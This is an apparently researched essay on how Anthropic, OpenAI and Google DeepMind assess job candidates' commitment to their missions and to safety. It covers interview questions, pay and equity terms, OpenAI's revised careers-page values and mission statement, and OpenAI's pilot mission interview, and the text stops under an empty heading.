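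The scenario itself is also a problem because it combines losing the money with ending the work, and some researchers would mind the second much more. An interviewer could separate the two by asking how the candidate would feel about a long pause on full pay. A candidate might also object to the decision because of the mission. Someone who accepts Anthropic's bet on being at the frontier could reasonably be alarmed to see it drop out, since less careful companies would then be in the lead. That answer is thoughtful and has nothing to do with greed, but an interviewer listening for willingness to sacrifice might take it for an evasion.

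The question can also serve as a warning, and I suspect this is where it does the most good.

The warning works even on people who lie in reply, because they have still heard that the company might one day put safety ahead of the value of their shares. Anthropic gives investors a similar warning in its prospectus, which describes the company's duty to balance their financial interests against the public benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. A candidate can weigh the same risk and go elsewhere. But the warning is easy to ignore when the shares have risen nearly sixteenfold in about a year.

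Josh Millet, who runs the hiring-test company Criteria Corp, argues in The State of AI that shared values predict who stays at a company and who "speaks up when speaking up costs them something". Millet sells assessments, and even if he is right about values, it doesn't follow that a hypothetical about the share price measures them. (How well interviewers can detect a prepared answer is a question for the research on faking.)

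An employee who is willing to speak up may also decide to leave. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over the dangers of AI two months before he would have owned any of his equity outright, as he told Axios in September 2026. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His resignation is much stronger evidence about his priorities than anything he could have said in an interview. But Anthropic also lost an employee who would put safety before money, which is the sort of person the question seems designed to find.

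### How the hypothetical compares with Anthropic's own decisions

Axios compares the question with two choices Anthropic has made in public. The first was its refusal to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

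Anthropic lost government contracts over its refusal, and it warns in the prospectus that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections. But a stand on principle can also attract customers. Axios points out that the Claude app reached number one in the US app store charts after the dispute, and that it isn't clear the refusal reduced revenue overall.

Axios makes the same point about the second choice, Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. The restriction presumably lost Anthropic some sales, though it was fairly short for models of that class. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and in June *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced the release of a comparable model for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

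The third case came after the Axios report. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This is closer to the interview question than either earlier case, because Anthropic was slowing its central business for safety reasons when it already had public shareholders. It also went further than some observers expected. A month before, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

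The size of the sacrifice is harder to judge. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's stock traded above $110 the day after the announcement, up from about $82 a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), which connects the rise with the company's inclusion in stock indexes. The rise therefore doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, but it did increase the wealth of staff who held shares that week.

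None of these decisions came close to sending the stock to zero. They resemble the milder question that some applicants remembered, about safety trade-offs that might affect revenue. A candidate's answer to that question is probably more useful to Anthropic, because an employee is much more likely to face a delayed launch and a disappointing quarter than the end of the company. Such trade-offs are likely to recur. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that the company admits that its success depends on having the best models and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

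### What the pay terms reveal about motive

Charities pay badly, mostly because they have to, and this deters people who are there for the money. Anthropic can't easily use low pay to test commitment while it competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI for researchers. Fore found it advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade, when it had more than 500 open roles, about 90 of them in sales. The pay attracts the applicants the question is meant to screen out, and gives them a reason to rehearse their answers. Aline Lerner, the founder of interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that a few thousand dollars of coaching makes sense if it raises a candidate's salary by $200,000.

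A source told Axios that Anthropic doesn't negotiate its offers. This prevents confident negotiators from earning more than equally good colleagues, and the company avoids bidding for people who care most about pay. But it is a weak test of motive, because accepting the first offer is a sacrifice only if the offer is low. A candidate who asks for more money to support a sick relative may also have better reasons than a wealthy candidate who accepts the first offer.

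The donation scheme is more informative. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity one for one, up to 25% of their grant, so someone with a grant worth $4 million could give away $1 million and have the company add another $1 million. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Unlike an interview answer, a gift of shares costs the giver money, but it comes after hiring, so it can't help an interviewer choose. It also complicates the stock-to-zero question. Someone who had promised half her shares to a malaria charity would have an unselfish reason to dread the stock's collapse, but if she told the interviewer that it would make her very unhappy, she might sound as if she wanted the money for herself.

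## What did OpenAI change when it put "AGI focus" first in 2023?

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI replaced all the core values on its careers page. Until then it had wanted people to be audacious, thoughtful, unpretentious, impact-driven, collaborative and growth-oriented. The five new values were "AGI focus", "intense and scrappy", "scale", "make something people love" and "team spirit".

OpenAI changed the values between 25 September, when an Internet Archive copy of the page still listed the six old ones, and 12 October, when Semafor reported the new ones. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’* (2023) gives a longer window, up to 16 October, and credits Business Insider with noticing the change first.

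OpenAI did not immediately answer Semafor's request for comment. The Independent also asked whether the company was changing direction, and TechRound noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained the change. It doesn't seem to have done so since, so any account of its motives is inferred from the wording.

OpenAI had made small edits to the list before. OpenAI (2022) called one of the values "Pragmatic & Impact-Driven" and welcomed "heterogeneity of thought". By March 2023 the company had dropped "pragmatic" and changed "heterogeneity" to "diversity". After the autumn rewrite, Al-Sibai asked in *The Ever-So-Ethical OpenAI Just Replaced Its “Core Values” With Completely Different Ones* whether values that a company could swap so easily had ever been core. It's a fair question, but a careers page is partly an advertisement, so a company can rewrite it without changing how the company works.

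### What OpenAI dropped and what it kept

A March 2023 archived copy of OpenAI's *Join us in shaping the future of technology* (2023) preserves the old explanations. The new list keeps some of them under other names.

| Old value | How OpenAI explained it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Audacious | Making "bold bets" and defying established norms | No direct equivalent, though "Scale" is also about ambition |
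| Thoughtful | Thoroughly considering the consequences of the work, and welcoming "diversity of thought" | No equivalent |
| Unpretentious | Doing "boring work" and not needing to have the best ideas | Mostly moved into "Intense and scrappy" |
| Impact-driven | Caring about "real-world implications and applications" | Partly in "Make something people love" |
| Collaborative | Making advances through work across several teams | Renamed "Team spirit" |
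| Growth-oriented | Learning continuously and valuing feedback | No equivalent |

The new explanations are blunter. Under "AGI focus", OpenAI committed to building "safe, beneficial AGI" with a massive positive impact on humanity's future. "Intense and scrappy" meant working hard and urgently, often on unglamorous tasks. OpenAI called scale "magic" and advised, "When in doubt, scale it up." It said its products should have a "transformatively positive effect on people’s lives". Under "Team spirit", it told staff that "Nothing is someone else’s problem."

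The Independent reported that OpenAI had replaced words like "thoughtful" and "collaborative" with "intense and scrappy". The headings changed that way, but the report is misleading about collaboration, which OpenAI still credited with its biggest advances. The new list lost thoughtfulness, however. Business2Community, which compared the lists value by value, found traces of it in the commitment to safe AGI, but people can share that goal without being in the habit of considering the consequences of their work. Business2Community also paired "Growth-oriented" with "Scale", which doesn't really fit, because the old value was about people learning from feedback and the new one was about making things bigger.

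The new list of values mentions safety more than the old one did, so it would be too simple to conclude that OpenAI dropped safety. None of the six old explanations contained the word "safe". It appeared only in the introduction to the March page, in the phrase "safe and beneficial AI systems". In the autumn, OpenAI changed "AI systems" to "AGI" and put the phrase into the first of its values.

What OpenAI said about disagreement changed more clearly. It no longer said that it welcomed diversity of thought, and it now wrote that teams' overall purpose and goals "have to remain perfectly aligned", even as their identities became increasingly different. A candidate with doubts about the goal would have found more encouragement on the old page, although the two statements are compatible, since people can agree on a goal and still argue about methods.

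### Two ways to read "out of scope"

The line that attracted the most attention immediately follows the promise to build safe, beneficial AGI: "Anything that doesn’t help with that is out of scope."

By putting "AGI focus" first, OpenAI may have adopted a new, narrower test of whether work served its purpose. A project could then be useful, popular and even profitable and still not belong there. Suppose a researcher wanted to adapt language models to interpret testimony in court. Before the change, she could have defended the project by its effect on the people in the courtroom, but afterward she would also have needed to explain how it brought AGI closer or made it safer.

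The line may also have stated more plainly what had been in the Charter since 2018. OpenAI's mission was already about AGI, and its careers page opened with this in October 2022. The March 2023 version didn't mention AGI, so in that respect the autumn rewrite restored something applicants could have read a year earlier.

In 2023, then, OpenAI kept its old goal but made it exclusive. In the Charter, OpenAI says it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. It expects AI to affect society broadly before AGI arrives and says it will try to lead in the areas that fit its mission and expertise. It also commits to providing "public goods" such as published safety and policy research. All of these activities might pass the 2023 test, but someone would have to argue that they do.

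How hard that would be depends on what counts as helping. OpenAI (2024), a post about the company's structure, explains that by 2020 it needed to show investors that its technology could earn money before AGI existed, so it built its first product. If revenue counts as help, almost any profitable product is in scope. If it doesn't, a product needs another justification. OpenAI gives one in the same post, saying it learned from releasing the product how different real-world safety was from what it had expected in the lab.

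What "AGI focus" means also depends on the definition of AGI. Al-Sibai pointed out that in February 2023 Altman had described it as systems "generally smarter than humans", a higher bar than the median co-worker he spoke of later that year. Work that helps to build one kind of system doesn't always help to build the other.

OpenAI staff do seem to argue about scope. Fidji Simo, an executive who had joined four months earlier, wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10*, on the company's tenth anniversary in December 2025, that colleagues often debate whether even a widely successful product "would be a distraction from our mission". But Simo also praises a video app and a shopping agent that grew out of research. If a shopping agent counts as serving the mission, the standard can't be very strict. The post is promotional, and Simo names no product that OpenAI rejected as a distraction.

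The larger change for job candidates was that one of OpenAI's values now described the company's purpose. The six old values were all adjectives describing a person, and someone with no opinion about AGI could have had all six qualities. Once "AGI focus" was on the list, an applicant could no longer match every value through good conduct alone.

### Did the new list change who got hired?

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because the company hasn't published figures on whom it accepted and why, and no interview questions or scoring forms from before and after October 2023 are public to compare. Even a change in the staff would be hard to attribute to the list, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the people who apply to the maker of a famous product are bound to differ from those who used to apply to a research lab.

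The closest thing to evidence is a July 2025 online talk that OpenAI's head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave to about 11,000 people. According to the transcript in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), he said the company looked for ownership, a scrappy builder's mentality, curiosity, motivation, excellence, humility and team players. "Scrappy" and the emphasis on teams match the 2023 values. He didn't list "AGI focus" or "Scale", although he said that the mission of building AGI attracts many applicants.

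Quiñonero Candela was in his fifth week in the job and was working from notes his recruiters had prepared, which if anything makes the talk better evidence of how recruiters thought. If recruiters had been marking candidates against the five published values, it would have been natural to list those values in a talk on how to get hired. The omission is only weak evidence that they weren't, since he was also simplifying for a large audience.

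### From "AGI focus" to "feel the AGI"

OpenAI later replaced the 2023 list too. The latest known version, on its careers page by September 2026, has four values (humanity first, act with humility, feel the AGI, and ship joy) and four operating principles.

OpenAI probably replaced the 2023 values between 5 August 2025, when the University of Miami's careers blog post *Get a Job at OpenAI* (2025) still listed them, and 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki, a reference site, stored a copy of the later version of the page. The change could have come earlier if the university was repeating old material, as careers blogs often do.

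Judging by their titles, the new values partly reverse the 2023 rewrite. "Act with humility" resembles "Unpretentious", which no longer had its own heading after the rewrite. "Ship joy" looks like a successor to "Make something people love". Scale and intensity are no longer separate values. AGI has moved from first to third, behind humanity, though OpenAI may not intend the order as a ranking.

"Feel the AGI" was a slogan among staff years before it was an official value. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, constantly repeated it to express the idea that OpenAI was close to its ultimate goal. He led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party, and staff made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for their internal chat. The party was about ten months before the values changed, so "AGI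 focus" may have brought the public list closer to how staff already talked.

Hao and Warzel were writing about the board's dismissal of Altman, which came five weeks after Semafor reported the new values and lasted only a few days. In a short note on their Atlantic article, also titled *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, the programmer Willison thought the article strongly supported one explanation of the crisis, that people at OpenAI disagreed deeply about whether to bring products to market quickly or to put safety research and cautious progress towards AGI first. The 2023 list gave both sides something to cite, since a researcher could point to "safe, beneficial AGI" and a product manager to "Make something people love", but it gave them little help in deciding between the two.

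The slogan's meaning has also changed somewhat. Sutskever was talking about how near AGI was. Simo, who says that people at OpenAI often talk about "feeling the AGI", explains it as a deep belief that AGI is possible and "worth building", because intelligence has driven every major leap in human progress. Someone who expected AGI to take another thirty years could share Simo's belief but would have felt out of place chanting at the party. Both versions require a belief in AGI that "AGI focus" did not, since a sceptic could focus on AGI simply because it was the job.

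The newer values fit poorly with Altman's five principles of April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reads those principles as a move away from AGI and towards getting AI to as many people as possible. Desmarais also reports that Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. Yet "feel the AGI" was already on the careers page. The two documents may differ in tone because Altman was addressing a public worried about concentrated power, while a careers page is for people who might want to build the technology.

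Altman also calls his five principles "operating principles", the name OpenAI also gives the four on its careers page. He promises the company will be open about "when, how, and why" these principles change. It isn't clear that the promise covers the careers page. OpenAI gave no such account of the change to its values in 2023.

### The mission statement is a separate text

OpenAI's mission statement has changed separately from its values, but press coverage sometimes confuses the two. The headline of *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) calls "safely" a "core value", but the word was in the mission statement on OpenAI's tax forms, not in any of the known values lists.

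American nonprofits have to describe their mission on an annual tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's wording from every return for 2016 to 2024. Willison notes that this wording carries some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

In 2016, OpenAI's stated goal was to develop "digital intelligence" for the good of everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. The 2018 form dropped the promise of openness. In 2021, OpenAI began to describe its mission as building "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and said it would "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself instead of helping the world to do so. The 2022 form added the word "safely", so that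 the goal was AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the 2023 form was the same. In the 2024 form, OpenAI cut nearly everything, leaving a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

That form came out in November 2025, and the missing word became news the following February. Some of the coverage was inaccurate. "Safely" was in only two earlier filings, those for 2022 and 2023, not in all of them as Gioino writes. The forms before those mentioned "safe" AI, so it is correct that all reference to safety has now gone. The six changes in the headline are six versions, so there were five changes.

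The single sentence was not new either. OpenAI had used it in its 2018 Charter, and says in its 2024 post that it rephrased its mission this way in 2019. Its comment that the words changed "to serve the same goal" is about that rewording and doesn't explain why "safely" was later removed from the tax form. One innocent explanation is that OpenAI was finally bringing an old form into line with the mission it used everywhere else. It can't simply have forgotten about the text, though, because someone there had added "safely" to the form for 2022, well after the supposed rewording.

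The deletion matters more to Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University who noticed it while reading the tax form. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he points out that the same edit removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", around the time that OpenAI was becoming a more conventional business. He takes the two deletions as an explicit signal that the company now ranks profit above safety. A tax form is limited evidence for that conclusion, and Ebrahim acknowledges that OpenAI still discusses safety when it explains its mission elsewhere.

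Ebrahim's argument about accountability is better. In October 2025 OpenAI split into a nonprofit foundation and a public benefit corporation. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that both would have the same mission, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the corporation must advance that mission as stated. Ebrahim thinks it will be hard to hold either board responsible for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

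A defender of the shorter mission statement could argue that "safely" was redundant, because AGI that caused a disaster would hardly benefit all of humanity. The restructuring agreement also lets a committee of the foundation's board halt a product release because of its risks. On questions of safety and security, it requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission and not the company's finances, although OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from its statement of that mission.

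## How does OpenAI test commitment to its mission?

For most of its history, OpenAI seems to have had no separate interview about its mission. Interviewers asked about motives during other conversations. In October 2026, the company began trying out a dedicated "mission interview" with applicants to two departments. Its earliest known test of commitment was for existing employees.

### Pay and the Charter

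Hao (2020) spent three days at OpenAI's office before writing *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* for MIT Technology Review. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quotes her finding that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer at the time, recited the document "like scripture". The Next Web gives no figures, so it is unclear how much adherence to the Charter affected pay.

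Staff could adhere to the Charter and still disagree about when AGI would arrive, since OpenAI calls the timeline "uncertain" in the Charter. Hao describes a yearly vote on the question, in which employees' guesses varied widely and half the lab bet on AGI arriving within 15 years.

A manager who judges an employee by the Charter has much more evidence than an interviewer who judges an applicant by it. The manager has watched the employee work for months and may know whether she shared her safety research or admitted a conflict of interest. The interviewer has little besides what the applicant says, and anyone can learn the one-page Charter in an evening.

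But tying pay to a document also gives people a lasting reason to profess belief in it. An employee whose salary depends on sounding committed has to do so for years, rather than the day or two required of an applicant, and may stop mentioning doubts that managers ought to hear. It also matters who decides what adherence means. A researcher who concluded in 2020 that a careful rival was within two years of AGI, and that OpenAI should therefore drop its own work and help, would have been following the Charter almost to the letter, but she probably wouldn't have received a raise for it.

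It isn't clear how long the practice lasted. In an undated advertisement for a recruiting manager, OpenAI wrote that it wanted teams "aligned with OpenAI’s cultural values and mission", which may or may not include the Charter. In Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*, a former engineer recalled that OpenAI promoted people who had good ideas and could carry them out, and cared less than its rivals about office politics or presentations to the whole company. This suggests that other things counted for more, though it is one person's impression and concerns promotion rather than pay. The review forms could have kept a line about the Charter that made little difference. Altman published new principles in April 2026 without the promise to stop and assist a rival, so a manager who still graded staff on the Charter would also have to decide which document to use.

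### What the interview guide leaves open

In its *Interview guide*, OpenAI lists commitment to its mission as one of its hiring criteria but doesn't explain how interviewers judge it. For engineering interviews, OpenAI says it looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, optimal performance and good test coverage, but it gives no comparable list for mission commitment. The first call is the only stage at which OpenAI tells candidates to expect questions about their motives. The final interviews concentrate on the candidate's area of expertise. A recruiter may ask for references at the end, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it asks referees about anything other than the candidate's work.

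The recommended reading has a similar gap. Besides the Charter, OpenAI suggests a deep learning textbook and an online course in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding it for good results. An interviewer can quickly find out whether a candidate has understood the textbook, but it is much less clear what a good answer about the Charter would be, since a candidate might know it well and still think much of it unwise.

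A small difference in wording could also matter to some candidates. The official mission is to *ensure* that AGI benefits everyone, and under the Charter OpenAI could fulfil it by helping somebody else. In the guide, the mission is to *build* safe artificial intelligence, and recruiters tend to use that version too. A person who cares a great deal that AGI goes well, and who thinks OpenAI might sometimes have to hold back for that reason, fits the official mission better than the guide's version.

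OpenAI says in the guide that it wants every candidate to go through a consistent process, though individual experiences may differ. The published coding criteria give interviewers something in common to look for, but consistency in judging mission commitment would depend on instructions that OpenAI hasn't published, if it has any.

### What recruiters tell candidates

Quiñonero Candela, the head of recruiting, listed motivation as one of seven qualities in his July 2025 talk. He said the theme connecting them was that the company wanted "doers who do things".

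According to OpenAI's transcript, he explained motivation with the question "why do you want to come here" and immediately added that it mattered less whether someone was an AI expert. OpenAI's residency programme had taken in researchers from physics and biochemistry, and the host, Natalie Cone, remembered a professional poker player. So part of what he meant by motivation was eagerness to learn, which can make up for a lack of experience. But someone can be eager to learn without caring whether AGI benefits humanity.

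OpenAI's head of recruiting also sorted people's reasons for joining into four groups: the mission, the culture, the chance to do cutting-edge research with a lot of computing power, and the colleagues. A candidate drawn mainly by the computing power could therefore honestly give that reason, which he considered common. An interviewer might not like that answer as much as one about the mission.

Pay wasn't among the four. He advised candidates not to spend interview time asking about compensation, level or location, and not to lead with their titles. He said he respected people's wish to advance, but there was "a time and a place for that". In *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*, Forlini (2026) found many OpenAI positions with salaries above $300,000 before stock, and cited an anonymous post on Blind about a $935,000-a-year offer to an engineer with six years' experience.

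OpenAI's recruiters ask candidates to leave money for later, whereas Anthropic's interviewers bring it up themselves. A candidate who wants to work at OpenAI only for the stock can easily follow that advice. If interviewers hold an early question about pay or location against a candidate, they will mostly penalise people who haven't watched the talk, such as a parent who wants to know whether the job means moving to San Francisco.

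Quiñonero Candela argued that motives matter because there is no blueprint for building this technology or releasing it responsibly, so OpenAI has to give people a lot of autonomy. Culture, he said, is what people do when nobody is watching. He also told a story about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was asked at a research conference what it would take for him to trust AI. Ma answered that he would need to know who had built it and what their intentions and values were.

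If that is right, an AI company should closely examine the intentions and values of the people it hires. Quiñonero Candela didn't say how OpenAI's interviewers do this. He had previously led the company's preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, and he loved that it designed tests to replace "vibe-based discussions", but he described no such test for applicants.

A few days after the talk, his recruiters put their advice into a short sheet, *How to Stand Out to OpenAI Recruiters*. It moves the question of motive to the top, telling candidates to be ready to answer "Why OpenAI?" thoughtfully. It then lists ownership, agency, being a builder, and curiosity as four key qualities. Humility and teamwork, which Quiñonero Candela had said were especially close to his heart, don't get their own entries. Ethics comes up once, under curiosity, where the recruiters write that responsible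 AI needs people who are curious about "the ethical implications of their work". This requires fairly little of candidates, because someone can be curious about a product's ethical implications without changing the product in response.

The recruiters also suggest practising with ChatGPT's voice mode. That same year, Anthropic was asking applicants to write about their motives without any help from AI. OpenAI seems fairly relaxed about rehearsal, perhaps because it is mostly thinking of technical questions, where practice helps people answer more clearly but doesn't give them new knowledge. But ChatGPT can supply an applicant's entire answer to "Why OpenAI?"

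OpenAI addressed the subject again in September 2025, in an online session with Red Avila, a recruiter, and Sarah Warkov, who finds candidates for the company to approach. It advertised concrete advice on "demonstrating alignment with OpenAI’s mission", along with tips on writing a clear résumé and preparing for coding interviews. OpenAI's short summary of the session, on its page *AI at Work* (2026), says the company recruits people motivated by "curiosity, humility, and concern for safety", and connects these qualities with advancing AI on democratic values rather than authoritarian ones.

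Concern for safety had not been one of the seven qualities in July. The recruiters may have had different priorities from their boss, or whoever wrote the summary may have used the mission's language. Either way, a candidate who heard the July talk would prepare examples of things they had built quickly with little help, while one who read the September summary might look for a time when they had slowed something down.

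### Two accounts from people who got in

Both speakers in the July talk also described how OpenAI had hired or welcomed them. Quiñonero Candela said that a day or two after his own interviews, his recruiter told him people had appreciated his humility in being willing to take a job several levels below others he could have had. At first he didn't see why that mattered.

The interviewers were judging Quiñonero Candela by his actions, which were better evidence of motive than a speech about the mission would have been. But this sacrifice is easier for some people than for others. He had spent ten years at Facebook and two as a technical fellow at LinkedIn. A candidate at the start of a career has no senior title to give up, and one supporting a family on a single salary may want the higher level for reasons other than ego.

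Cone recalls that on her first day at OpenAI, a co-founder took her for a very brisk walk and asked why she wanted to join. She had a background in the arts and in running online communities, and thought an outsider would be useful because she wouldn't take anything for granted. It was a good answer about what she could contribute, but OpenAI had already hired her, so the question may just have been friendly conversation.

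Neither mentioned a separate values interview. Both were hired and were speaking on their employer's platform, so their stories are weak evidence about how OpenAI treats candidates whose reasons it doesn't like.

### The mission interview

Forlini reported on 5 October 2026 that OpenAI had begun piloting a separate mission interview, starting with candidates for its marketing and human resources teams. She calls it a new step, which suggests that applicants to those teams had no such interview before. OpenAI told her that it wanted to give candidates time to discuss how they would contribute to the mission, and to learn how they think, including their judgment and ability to weigh trade-offs. The interviewer comes from a different team. OpenAI is also creating a training programme to certify interested employees to conduct these interviews.

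The use of an outsider resembles Anthropic's culture interview, and Forlini compares it with Amazon, which trains employees as "bar raisers" to assess candidates for other teams. A certified interviewer should be more consistent than a volunteer with a list of suggested questions, provided that trainees rate the same answers as other people and discuss the differences. OpenAI will need a fair number of certified interviewers. It had about 8,000 employees and 830 open roles at the time. If it extended the interview to all of those roles and met four finalists for each, it would need more than 3,300 mission interviews.

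OpenAI hasn't said why it began with marketing and human resources. They are a slightly odd choice if the point is to protect the public, because a researcher who decides how to test a model can do far more harm than someone who plans its advertising. They make more sense for a trial. Human resources staff will presumably help run the interview later, so it is reasonable for them to have sat through it, and marketers have to explain the mission to the public.

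An OpenAI representative told Forlini that there is no "right" answer and that scepticism and disagreement are welcome. Some answers must still be better than others, because OpenAI wants a consistent measure for comparing new employees across teams. Interviewers are probably supposed to assess a candidate's reasoning rather than their conclusion.

In a hypothetical interview, an interviewer might ask a marketing candidate how she would promote a ChatGPT feature that answers health questions well but occasionally fails to recognise an emergency. She might advertise it widely, because many people can't afford a doctor, and put a warning about emergencies in the first line of every advertisement. Another candidate might start with nurses, who would notice the failures. A fair interviewer could give both answers high marks, and a lower mark to a candidate who said only that OpenAI's products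 change lives.

This would be a decent test of judgment but an incomplete test of commitment, since a person who reasons well about health advertising might be just as happy to do it for a pharmaceutical company. The interviewer would have to ask separately why the candidate wants to do this work at OpenAI, and it is harder to believe that this question has "no right answer". An applicant who said that AGI will probably benefit nobody would likely get a lower mark than one who wanted to help it benefit everyone, even if both argued well.

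Testing candidates' judgment may be more useful than testing their commitment, because people can agree on OpenAI's mission and disagree about how to achieve it. Big Think describes a split inside the company. Altman's side held that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to create AGI, while others thought private capital would get in the way of its intended purpose. People on either side could have given a moving answer to "Why OpenAI?", but a question about trade-offs would have been more likely to reveal their disagreement.

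### How much can the answer count?

In most departments, candidates still seem to go through the older process, in which interviewers ask about the mission alongside everything else. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives these questions, but under this arrangement technical skill could outweigh a lack of commitment. For example, if five interviewers each mark a candidate out of ten and reserve one mark for mission commitment, an engineer who doesn't care about the mission loses five marks out of 50. She can still beat a fully committed rival by earning six more technical marks.

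If one of the five interviews were entirely about the mission, the same engineer could lose ten marks there and would need a much bigger technical lead to make up for them. A former recruiter says a low rating in Anthropic's culture interview usually ends the application. If the mission interview worked the same way, she would probably be rejected for a low rating there, however good her code was.

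Spreading the question across five interviewers reduces the damage from one interviewer's odd taste. But each may assume that a colleague has covered the subject. And if nobody has defined mission commitment, an interviewer who simply didn't warm to a candidate can write that the person seemed uninterested in the mission, which would be hard to disprove.

Written notes would help interviewers compare candidates' motives. Quiñonero Candela said he was "religious" about interview feedback, which he wanted complete and within a couple of hours. He hoped that AI transcription tools would make comparisons between candidates fairer. They could if interviewers asked candidates similar questions, but if one candidate discussed the Charter and another discussed test coverage, even perfect transcripts wouldn't help anyone compare their motives.

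Under the older process, mission commitment probably matters most in the first call and in close decisions at the end. Quiñonero Candela said that every new job description brings in so many applications that his team struggled to reply to everyone. A recruiter with that many applicants has little reason to advance someone who can't explain why they applied. When two finalists have done equally well, the one who talked convincingly about the mission has an advantage. Between those stages, a strong technical performance would probably outweigh a merely dutiful answer about the mission.

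### What an emphasis on agency selects for

Candidates can show agency more easily than commitment. In the advice sheet, recruiters ask for times when candidates made decisions autonomously, and most people with a few years' experience can describe one, with dates and results. Evidence of caring about humanity is harder to produce on demand. An interviewer who considers both equally important may therefore take more detailed notes on agency and give it more weight in the decision.

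Quiñonero Candela was proud that at OpenAI there is "no sitting around asking for permission". He would mention a problem he had no time for, and a few days later find that a colleague had started on it. The former engineer in Windows Central recalled that the company had no master plan and often changed direction, so people who wait for instructions would presumably be miserable there.

But the same habit looks different when the work is dangerous. An engineer might discover, the night before a launch, that a filter meant to block advice on making weapons misses some requests in Portuguese. One kind of engineer would write a patch, test it quickly and let the launch go ahead. Another would wake the person in charge and say the launch has to wait. Both show agency, and the second probably did the harder thing, because it makes her unpopular and she may be wrong. In an interview, however,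 the first can describe a product that shipped on time, while the second can only describe a delay, which she can't prove was necessary if nothing bad happened.

Quiñonero Candela seemed aware of the danger. He said that only a culture of "fearlessness and responsibility" holds a large team of autonomous people together, and in the sheet they wrote, his recruiters ask for long-term solutions and "not just quick fixes". Interviewers could test for responsibility as directly as they do for agency by asking candidates about a time when they could have gone ahead with something but chose not to. Neither Quiñonero Candela nor his recruiters suggested that candidates prepare for that question.

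## How does Google DeepMind assess candidates' values?

Google DeepMind had a separate interview about its culture and mission before Anthropic existed and at least six years before OpenAI tried one. Behbahani and colleagues describe the interview in an undated article, but its accompanying video, Google DeepMind's *Women at DeepMind* (2020), came out on 23 June 2020.

Behbahani, a research scientist, remembered four phases of hiring: a chat with a recruiter; technical interviews, including a quiz on mathematics, statistics, computer science and machine learning; a series of half-hour conversations with researchers; and a culture interview. Behbahani advised applicants to find out what the mission was and consider where their own plans fitted into it. This is less demanding than Anthropic's request for a moral quandary. A biologist who wanted to use machine learning to study proteins could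 have answered well without an opinion on AGI.

In May 2022, DeepMind advertised jobs on two AI alignment teams, and an applicant asked in the comments whether the same four phases applied. Rohin Shah, who was reviewing applications, confirmed that they did, though he thought the research and culture interviews took place at the same time. If he was right, candidates no longer needed the researchers' approval before the culture interview.

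### Who conducts the interview

Human resources staff seem to conduct this interview at DeepMind. In 2020 the recruitment team did it. *Initial Interview with a Recruiter*, a candidate's preparation notes for a management job in applied engineering, describes a 30-minute interview with a "People & Culture Partner" about working style, career aspirations and what matters to the candidate in a job and a company. The notes are undated but mention AlphaDev, a system DeepMind announced in June 2023. *Google DeepMind research engineer interview*, a guide from the coaching company IGotAnOffer, still lists a conversation with such a partner about motivation and culture in the final round.

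At DeepMind a few human resources specialists conduct these interviews, whereas at Anthropic the interviewer can come from any department, and OpenAI is training volunteers. DeepMind's ratings could be more consistent as a result, because its specialists hear far more answers than an engineer who interviews occasionally. But they may struggle to tell whether a researcher's story about a safety decision makes sense. The interview also lasts only half an hour, which leaves room for perhaps four questions and little time to ask what the candidate was thinking.

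### What candidates remember

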